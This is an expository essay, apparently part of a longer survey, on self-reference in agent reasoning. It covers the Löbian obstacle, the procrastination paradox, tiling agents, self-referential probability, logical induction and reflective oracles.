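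Fallenstein and Soares report another way for the chain of successors to continue without end, in which each agent trusts its successor only about certain sentences. There is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each proves the soundness schema for the next, restricted to sentences of the form "for every time t, P(t)", where a computer can check P(t) for any given t. "For every time t, the robot has not knocked over the tower by t" has this form. With some work, comparisons of total payoff can also be put in this form, if the payoffs are computable and later ones count for less. "The robot will finish the tower at some time" does not have this form, so the agent cannot conclude that it is true just because a successor has proved it.

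*Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a soundness schema in HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Earlier work by Kumar and others had described HOL inside itself, giving an outer HOL and an inner copy, and had shown that whatever the inner HOL proves is true in all its models. To make sure that a sentence means the same in both, Fallenstein and Kumar construct one particular model of the inner HOL. For each expression a user supplies, such as "the number after x", their program proves that the inner version denotes a copy of what the outer version denotes. If the inner HOL proves φ, then φ is true in this model, and so φ holds in the outer HOL.

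Fallenstein and Kumar have to assume something equivalent to a strongly inaccessible cardinal to obtain the model. This is an infinite size so large that ZFC cannot prove any set has it. The outer HOL makes this assumption but the inner HOL does not, so the inner one cannot trust a third copy in the same way. This is one step of the descent from T₇ to T₀. For systems that replace themselves repeatedly, Fallenstein and Kumar also implemented a parametric method called model polymorphism, which requires an infinite hierarchy of such cardinals. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) adds that the programming raised difficulties that had not been apparent from the theory. The worst came from HOL's use of expressions that apply to many types of object at once.

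### The procrastination paradox

The Löbian obstacle leaves an agent with too little trust in its later self. Fallenstein and Soares use a simple task to show what too much trust would do. A robot has to make sure that a button gets pressed, and it does not matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait. If it waits, it will be in exactly the same situation at the next step, with the same program. Suppose that we have simply given the robot the soundness schema for its own theory. It reasons:

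1. Suppose I wait. At the next step, I will either press the button or wait again, and I will wait only if I have proved that the button will still get pressed.
2. If I press it, it gets pressed.
3. If I have proved that it will still get pressed, then it will, by the soundness schema.
4. Either way the button gets pressed, so I may wait.

The robot waits. At the next step it finds the same proof and waits again, and it never presses the button.

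A robot that uses plain ZFC cannot take step 3. It has no proof that waiting is acceptable, so it presses the button at once. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle is how ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and that a good way around the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. The ZFC robot is more cautious than it needs to be, because if something delayed it for one step, it would press the button at the next. But it could not safely prove this about itself, because it would then wait at every step and what it had proved would be false.

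The button is also a useful test of the partial solutions. A robot that starts with T₇ can put off the task seven times, since each version trusts the next, but the version with T₀ has to press the button. The theories limited to claims about every time t do not let the robot justify waiting, because "the button will be pressed at some time" is not such a claim. Weaver's chain does worse, because each agent can meet its criterion by activating the next one, and nothing in the construction requires any of them to press the button. The button may never be pressed, yet no agent has proved anything false, because "assertible κ₁ times over" does not imply "true".

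*Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* finds the same failure in agents that use probabilities, but readers of the post questioned whether the failure matters. One pointed out that the robot's argument is an induction with no starting point, since each step relies on the next and none relies on an actual press. If there is a last step, the robot will press the button by then. Another reader doubted that anyone could keep putting off a task forever in real life, but also defended the paradox. This reader argued that even in an infinite situation, a person sees immediately that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it, so a theory that misses this has not captured how people reason.

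The robot's indifference to time is also essential. Suppose that pressing the button is worth 1 now, 1/2 at the next step, 1/4 at the one after, and so on. Waiting is then worth at most half as much as pressing now, so a sound theory cannot prove that it is just as good. The post's discussion suggests this kind of discounting as a repair but leaves open whether we want it for every goal. Discounting would make a wonderful civilization that lasted long enough and then died almost as good as one that lasted forever.

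### Do these results matter for agents that people build?

Bolander answered a similar question in April 2014, in MIRI's *Thomas Bolander on self-reference and agent introspection*. He said the paradoxes had already had a practical effect by driving researchers from predicates to modal operators, a move he had made himself since his 2003 thesis. Nested operators sort knowledge into levels, and Bolander thought this might be enough for a machine, since it seems to be enough for people. Children learn to reason about what others know about the world at around four and manage the next level at seven or eight, and adults rarely go beyond the third or fourth. He still expected self-reference to "always lurk in the background" and to influence which formalisms people chose. As far as he knew, neither industry nor government was using agents with this kind of introspection.

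His comparison with people is persuasive for a hospital robot that has to guess what a nurse knows. It is less persuasive for an agent that keeps rewriting itself, because each rewrite uses up a level, as in the descent from T₇.

A more basic objection is that learned systems do not decide by proof. Some coding agents now edit their own code, and researchers have kept the versions that score best on programming tests. This process never uses a soundness schema, so Löb's theorem does not apply to it. Its problem with trust is that a version that scores well may not be able to improve itself much further. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between the two abilities in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*.

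Their title refers to the Gödel machine, an earlier design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of their co-authors. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of itself once it proves the rewrite useful. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the Löbian obstacle applies to it, and that it also faces a stranger difficulty. The machine has to prove that a rewrite is better than continuing to run its present program. If its theory were inconsistent, continuing might lead it to accept the best possible rewrite because of a worthless proof. The machine cannot rule this out, so it cannot prove that any rewrite is strictly better than continuing.

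MIRI conceded in 2015 that real agents were unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs, but defended proofs as the best available model of how an agent could reason about a successor in general terms. Fallenstein and Soares add that an agent would probably use some formal logic to become very sure of a property of its successor's code, even if it used other methods elsewhere. They also expect similar failures in agents that don't use proofs. The procrastination paradox supports this expectation, because its argument requires only that an agent rely on its own later reasoning. The Löbian obstacle supports it less, since Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning. The obstacle is of little use for predicting how a learned system will behave, but it does show that we should not expect such a system to prove, by its own standards alone, that everything it will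 later accept by those standards is correct.

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, define trust in terms of preferences instead of proofs. An agent trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance, and a design tiles if an agent's earlier selves trust its later ones. They study agents that follow updateless decision theory and maximize expected utility. One type chooses its entire policy at once, meaning its response to every possible observation. If payoffs depend only on outward behavior, this agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because it could choose a policy that behaves as the rewritten agent would. Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes only one decision and so has no later decision to trust.

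Another type of agent chooses one action at a time, and it can have good reason to rewrite itself. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, although it would do better if it could force both choices to be green. Demski and colleagues therefore have to assume that the agent's choices don't fail to coordinate in this way. They also limit each rewrite to a single later choice.

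In Demski and colleagues' main theorem, the agent knows how it will choose later but not what it will choose, as the Vingean principle requires. The theorem also assumes that the agent does not underestimate how well that later choice will turn out. The researchers compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and admit that it comes close to violating the principle. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes the assumption. If the error in the agent's estimate is bounded, no rewrite will look better than the alternatives by more than that bound. For the agent to trust itself fully in the end, the error would have to shrink to zero for all possible rewrites together as the agent learned. Demski and colleagues think that theorems of this kind are still far from giving significant practical advice.

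*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) argues that self-modifying programs fell out of favor because nobody could check the modifications. It argues that this is now possible because proof checkers are practical and a language model can propose a modification along with a proof that it is safe. In Amin's example, each level of a tower of interpreters runs the level below, and a program can change how the interpreter above it handles function calls. The change needs a proof in Lean that everything that worked before still works the same way. The system accepted a change that lets a number act as multiplication, so that (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. It rejected one that would have doubled every numerical result. A program can also change the rules for accepting changes, but only if the next level up approves.

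No level in Amin's tower has to prove its own soundness. Each is governed by the level above, and all of them rely on Lean's kernel, a small proof-checking program that the tower does not modify. People trust the kernel for independent reasons, such as having read its code. The Löbian obstacle would return if the system had to approve a new, equally strong kernel using only proofs checked by the old one.

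## Self-reference with degrees of belief

An agent that either believes a sentence or doesn't has no consistent answer to the knower sentence. Degrees of belief don't always solve this problem. The agent could give a troublesome sentence a probability of 1/2, but if the sentence is about its own probability, 1/2 can be as bad an answer as any other.

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2016) adapts an example from Hilary Greaves. Alice is up for promotion, but her insecure boss will promote her only if she seems to lack confidence. She is a bad actor, so she will seem to lack confidence only if she does. She will get the promotion if and only if the probability she assigns to getting it is below 1/2.

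In a theory that contains arithmetic, the diagonal lemma provides a sentence with the same structure. Call it π (it has nothing to do with circles), and let P(π) be the agent's own probability for it:

π ↔ P(π) < 1/2

Suppose the agent's probabilities are coherent, meaning they obey the usual laws of probability. In particular, provably equivalent sentences have the same probability, and the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1. Suppose also that the agent knows its own probabilities exactly. For any number r, if P(φ) is below r, the agent is certain that P(φ) is below r, and if P(φ) is at least r, the agent is certain that P(φ) is at least r.

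1. If P(π) is below 1/2, the agent is certain that it is. This is equivalent to π, so P(π) = 1, which is not below 1/2.
2. If P(π) is at least 1/2, the agent is certain that it is. This is equivalent to ¬π, so P(π) = 0, which is not at least 1/2.

An answer of exactly 1/2 falls under case 2. The agent would know that its probability for π was not below 1/2, and therefore that π was false.

Andy Egan and Adam Elga concluded from similar cases that Alice should not believe the equivalence between her promotion and her own doubt. She can suspect that her boss is less consistent than he seems. But an agent can't reject the corresponding equivalence for π in this way, because it is a theorem of arithmetic.

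### Caie's case for incoherence

In 2013, Michael Caie argued that a rational agent may have to be incoherent. One reason he gives is that giving up coherence avoids the contradiction and lets the agent keep its self-knowledge. Another reason is accuracy. The Brier score measures inaccuracy as the average squared distance between each probability and the truth (1 for a true sentence, 0 for a false one). The usual accuracy arguments compare probabilities across all possible worlds, but Caie holds that an agent choosing a probability for π should consider only the world that would be actual if it made that choice.

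| P(π) | P(¬π) | Is π true? | Inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | no | 1 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | no | 1/4 |
| 1/2 | 1 | no | 1/8 |

The last pair is incoherent because its probabilities add up to 1.5, but no pair scores better. The agent is also correctly certain of ¬π, which means that its probability for π is at least 1/2.

Campbell-Moore shows that Caie's test gives stranger results for other sentences. If a sentence is true exactly when its probability is at most 1/2, the best answer is 1/2. The sentence is then true, but the agent is only half sure of it, so the agent does not know its own degree of belief. Giving up coherence therefore does not guarantee the self-knowledge it was meant to save. If a sentence is true exactly when its probability is between −1/4 and 1/2, the best answer is −1/4, unless we separately forbid negative probabilities. Benja Fallenstein noticed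 that the test can also require a probability of 1/2 for the sentence π and 0 for a trivially equivalent sentence.

Campbell-Moore rejects the test. She agrees with Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein that an agent should fit its beliefs to the world rather than make the world fit its beliefs. On this view, an agent should adopt the probabilities that are most accurate in the world as it is, given the probabilities it already has. If P(π) is now 1/3, then π is true and the best probability is 1. Once the agent adopts 1, π is false and the best probability is 0, and the best probability then keeps alternating between 1 and 0. The knower sentence alternates in the same way in Gorbow's revision semantics. This standard no longer favors incoherent probabilities, but it gives the agent no stable probability for π.

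### Giving up exact self-knowledge

The other solution is to deny that rational agents must know their own probabilities exactly. Philosophers often defend this requirement by arguing that an agent without such knowledge would accept bets that are sure to lose money. *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* (Roush, 2016) argues that even a gross failure of self-knowledge need not lead an agent to accept such bets. An agent could then give π a probability of 1/2 and be unsure whether the probability it gives π is below 1/2. *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen, 2021) argues for suspending judgment about sentences like π.

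Banning self-referential sentences from the language would also exclude ordinary remarks. *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore, 2015) gives the example of a candidate called Smith, who says that he doesn't have high credence in anything the next Prime Minister says today. Smith will be the next Prime Minister, though he doesn't know it, so his remark refers to itself.

Her solution gives some sentences a range of probabilities. It adapts Kripke's theory of truth, in which sentences get truth values in stages and some never get one. Suppose an agent considers three worlds equally likely, and ψ is true in one, false in another and has no value yet in the third. The probability of ψ is then at least 1/3 and at most 2/3, whatever value ψ gets in the third world, if any. So "P(ψ) is at least 0.3" is already true and "P(ψ) is at least 0.7" is already false, but "P(ψ) is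 at least 0.5" has no value yet. If ψ never gets a value in the third world, its probability remains the range from 1/3 to 2/3.

If an agent considers only the actual world possible, π would need to have a truth value before it could get one. It therefore never gets one, and its probability is the range from 0 to 1. By adding a truth predicate, Campbell-Moore can keep a principle of self-knowledge on which, if it is *true* that P(φ) is at least r, the agent is certain that it is. The principle does not apply to π, because neither "P(π) is at least 1/2" nor its negation is true in this sense.

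The drawback is that "π or not π" has no truth value either, so the agent is not certain of it. A version in her later thesis avoids this by representing the agent's beliefs as a set of ordinary probability functions, each of which assigns probability 1 to "π or not π". The set can contain one function that assigns 0 to π and another that assigns 1. Revising the first changes its value for π to 1, and revising the second changes it to 0, so the set stays the same even though each function changes.

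### Being right within every open interval

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way to keep both coherence and single numbers, in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a loophole in Tarski's theorem that a language cannot define its own truth. They require the agent to be right about its own probabilities only within open intervals, which exclude their endpoints. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

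if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1.

Suppose P(π) is 1/2. The agent is certain that P(π) is between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on. But each of these intervals contains numbers above and below 1/2, so the agent can remain unsure whether π is true. No other value works. If P(π) were 0.3, for example, the agent would be certain that P(π) is between 0.2 and 0.4, and therefore certain of π.

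The principle has to hold for all sentences at once. To show that this is possible, start with any coherent assignment P, and call another coherent assignment Q a correction of P if Q is certain of everything that the principle requires about P. We need an assignment that is a correction of itself. For π, the corrections are as follows:

- If P(π) is below 1/2, then Q(π) is 1.
- If P(π) is above 1/2, then Q(π) is 0.
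- If P(π) is exactly 1/2, then Q(π) can be any number from 0 to 1.

On a graph with P(π) on the horizontal axis and Q(π) on the vertical axis, this is a horizontal line at height 1, a vertical drop at P(π) = 1/2, and a horizontal line at height 0. The diagonal, where P(π) = Q(π), crosses the drop at height 1/2. If the agent had to know its probability exactly, Q(π) would have to be 0 when P(π) was 1/2. The drop would then be missing, and the diagonal would pass through the gap without meeting the graph.

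A generalization of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees such a crossing for all sentences together. It requires every assignment to have a correction, any mixture of two corrections to be a correction too, and the graph to have no gaps of this kind. The open intervals ensure the last condition. However, the proof gives no algorithm for finding a suitable assignment.

The agent can also be certain of something false. Let G be equivalent to "my probability for G is below 1".

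1. Suppose P(G) is below 1. Then it is below some rational number b that is also less than 1, and the agent is certain of this. The agent is therefore certain of G, so P(G) = 1, which is a contradiction.
2. So P(G) = 1. The agent is certain of G, which means it is certain that P(G) is below 1. This is false.
3. Suppose the agent were also certain that its probabilities are coherent and obey the interval principle. It could then go through step 1 itself and become certain that P(G) = 1, which contradicts what it is certain of in step 2.

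Part of the trust problem therefore remains. The agent is right about each of its probabilities to any degree of precision, but it can't be certain that it has this accuracy.

G also has the same defect as Gorbow's system KT. The agent is certain that P(G) is at least 1/n below 1 for some whole number n, but for each particular n, it is certain that P(G) is not that far below 1. Campbell-Moore criticizes the construction for failures of this kind.

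### Prices that settle on the threshold

Logical induction assigns probabilities that a computer can calculate. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) treats an agent's probabilities as market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a probability of 0.7 means that the agent will buy or sell shares at 70 cents. The agent publishes new prices each day, while a theorem prover slowly works out which sentences are provable. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits from it while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this condition.

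One self-referential test of a logical inductor uses, for each day n, a sentence that is true exactly if the inductor's price for it on day n is below 1/2. If the price were 40 cents every day, each sentence would be true, and a trader could make 60 cents per share by buying. If it were 60 cents every day, each sentence would be false, and the trader could make the same profit by selling. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the prices converge to 1/2, and that with any other threshold strictly between 0 and 1, they converge to that threshold.

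The definition requires the amount that a trader buys or sells to vary continuously with the price, so a trader cannot switch from a large purchase to a large sale when the price moves from slightly below the threshold to slightly above it.

Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the result with a friend who has a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that at exactly 10 a.m. tomorrow, you will give this very claim a probability below 80%. Your probability for the claim should drop if you become very confident that it is true, and rise if you become fairly confident that it is false. As 10 a.m. approaches, your probability gets so close to 80% that you cannot tell which side of 80% the scanner will show, and you think it is about 80% likely to show a value below.

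The theorem on self-knowledge explains how an agent can be unsure of this. It applies to any list of sentences and intervals, one pair for each day, that a computer can generate quickly. If the price of the day's sentence is inside or outside the interval by at least a small margin, the agent is almost certain which is the case. The margin and the remaining uncertainty both shrink to zero over time. The theorem does not cover a price that is closer to an endpoint than the margin, as happens with the brain scanner. The theorem is similar to Christiano and colleagues' principle, except that the agent only approaches accurate self-knowledge over time.

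Logical inductors also trust their later selves to some extent. Ideally, an agent that learns it will later give φ a probability above p would give φ a probability of at least p now. This fails when φ means "my later probability for φ will be below p", because an agent that learns its later probability will be above p should conclude that φ is false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore prove a version in which the agent's information about its later probability is slightly blurred. This helps an agent facing the Löbian obstacle, because it can expect its later conclusions to be reliable without proving that they are.

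The agent can also learn to expect that its theory will not produce a contradiction within any computable length of time. But it never becomes certain that the theory will never produce one. By Gödel's theorem, the theory cannot prove its own consistency, and the agent's probability for an unprovable sentence does not approach 1.

These theorems describe long-run behavior and do not guarantee that an agent will handle a particular sentence well by a given time. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on how fast prices converge are poor and that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently.

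### An oracle that can toss a coin

Two players in Matching Pennies each choose heads or tails. One wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If both players are deterministic programs, they cannot both predict each other correctly and play their best response, because whatever they choose, the loser would have won by switching. An oracle that reveals whether ordinary programs halt would not help, because it can't in general predict programs that use the oracle.

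*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes an oracle that can answer questions about programs that use it. O(M, p) is the question of whether program M returns 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle can answer at random.

Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program itself will return 1 with a probability above 1/2. The program returns 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Let q be the probability that the oracle answers yes.

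1. If q is above 1/2, the program returns 1 less than half the time. The oracle should then always answer no, so q should be 0.
2. If q is below 1/2, the program returns 1 more than half the time. The oracle should then always answer yes, so q should be 1.
3. If q is exactly 1/2, the program returns 1 exactly half the time. The oracle can then answer at random, so q can be 1/2.

The oracle therefore has to answer yes half the time and no the other half. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle meets the conditions for every program that is sure to halt and return 0 or 1.

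An agent can use this oracle to make decisions. Suppose action 0 pays $20 and action 1 pays $15, with utilities of 1 and 0.75. The agent writes a program that returns 1 with probability (utility of action 1 − utility of action 0 + 1)/2 = 0.375. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. The answer is no, so the agent takes action 0. If the two actions were equally good, the probability would be exactly 1/2 and the oracle could answer at random.

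This still works if the payoff depends on other agents that use the same oracle. In Matching Pennies, the oracle has to make each player choose heads half the time. In general, the agents play a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. For every Nash equilibrium, there is also an oracle that produces it, so if a game has several equilibria, which one the agents play depends on the oracle.

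A program can approximate some reflective oracles, although the oracle itself is not an ordinary program. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses such oracles to let players reason about each other's strategies without an infinite regress. "Limit-computable" means that a program's successive answers converge to the right one, but there may be no way to tell how close the current answer is.

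### Predicting a world that contains oneself

Most theories of learning agents treat an agent as separate from its environment. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents whose hypotheses are about entire universes, including the agents themselves. Such an agent predicts both its observations and its own actions. It therefore assigns probabilities to its own choices, which Levi's strong thesis forbids during deliberation.

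The agent's predictions will converge to the truth if the actual universe is among its hypotheses, a condition known as a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when the universe contains the agent. If the hypotheses are all the computable universes, an ideal agent that weighs all of them is not itself computable, so none of them contains it. Adding more powerful hypotheses does not necessarily help, because the agent then needs still more power to weigh them.

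Reflective oracles stop this escalation. Meulemans and colleagues let the agent and the universes use the same oracle. An agent that weighs all these universes with the oracle's help can then be part of one of them. Several such agents can predict each other consistently, even though each agent's behavior depends on what it predicts the others will do.

The oracle leaves open how an agent should use its predictions. Fallenstein and colleagues' agents consider only what their actions cause, so they defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues' agents also treat their own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will choose, so they can cooperate with a copy. Their initial assumptions favor universes that contain similar agents, because one description can cover several such agents. These results show what consistent self-prediction could look like in an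 ideal agent, but they do not provide an agent we could run.

### Exactness, computability and determinism

The table compares how these approaches handle π. The oracle's counterpart to π is the program that does the opposite of what the oracle predicts.

| Approach | Answer | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Caie's accuracy test | 1/2 for π and 1 for ¬π | coherence |
| Ranges of probability | anything from 0 to 1 | a single number, and certainty of "π or not π" |
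| Open intervals | 1/2 | exact self-knowledge and an algorithm |
| Logical induction | converges to 1/2 | exact self-knowledge and good answers by a known date |
| Reflective oracles | yes half the time | determinism and ordinary computability |

Logical induction is the most promising of these for an agent that has to run on a computer, although there is no useful limit on how long its guarantees take to hold. Its algorithm is deterministic, so anyone with enough computing time can work out whether each day's price is above, below or exactly at the threshold. If a logical inductor plays Matching Pennies by choosing heads whenever its price is below the threshold and tails otherwise, an opponent with time to calculate the price could win every round. Against a player that uses a reflective oracle, an opponent with the same oracle can do no better than break even on average, because the oracle's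 answer is random and not just hard to calculate.
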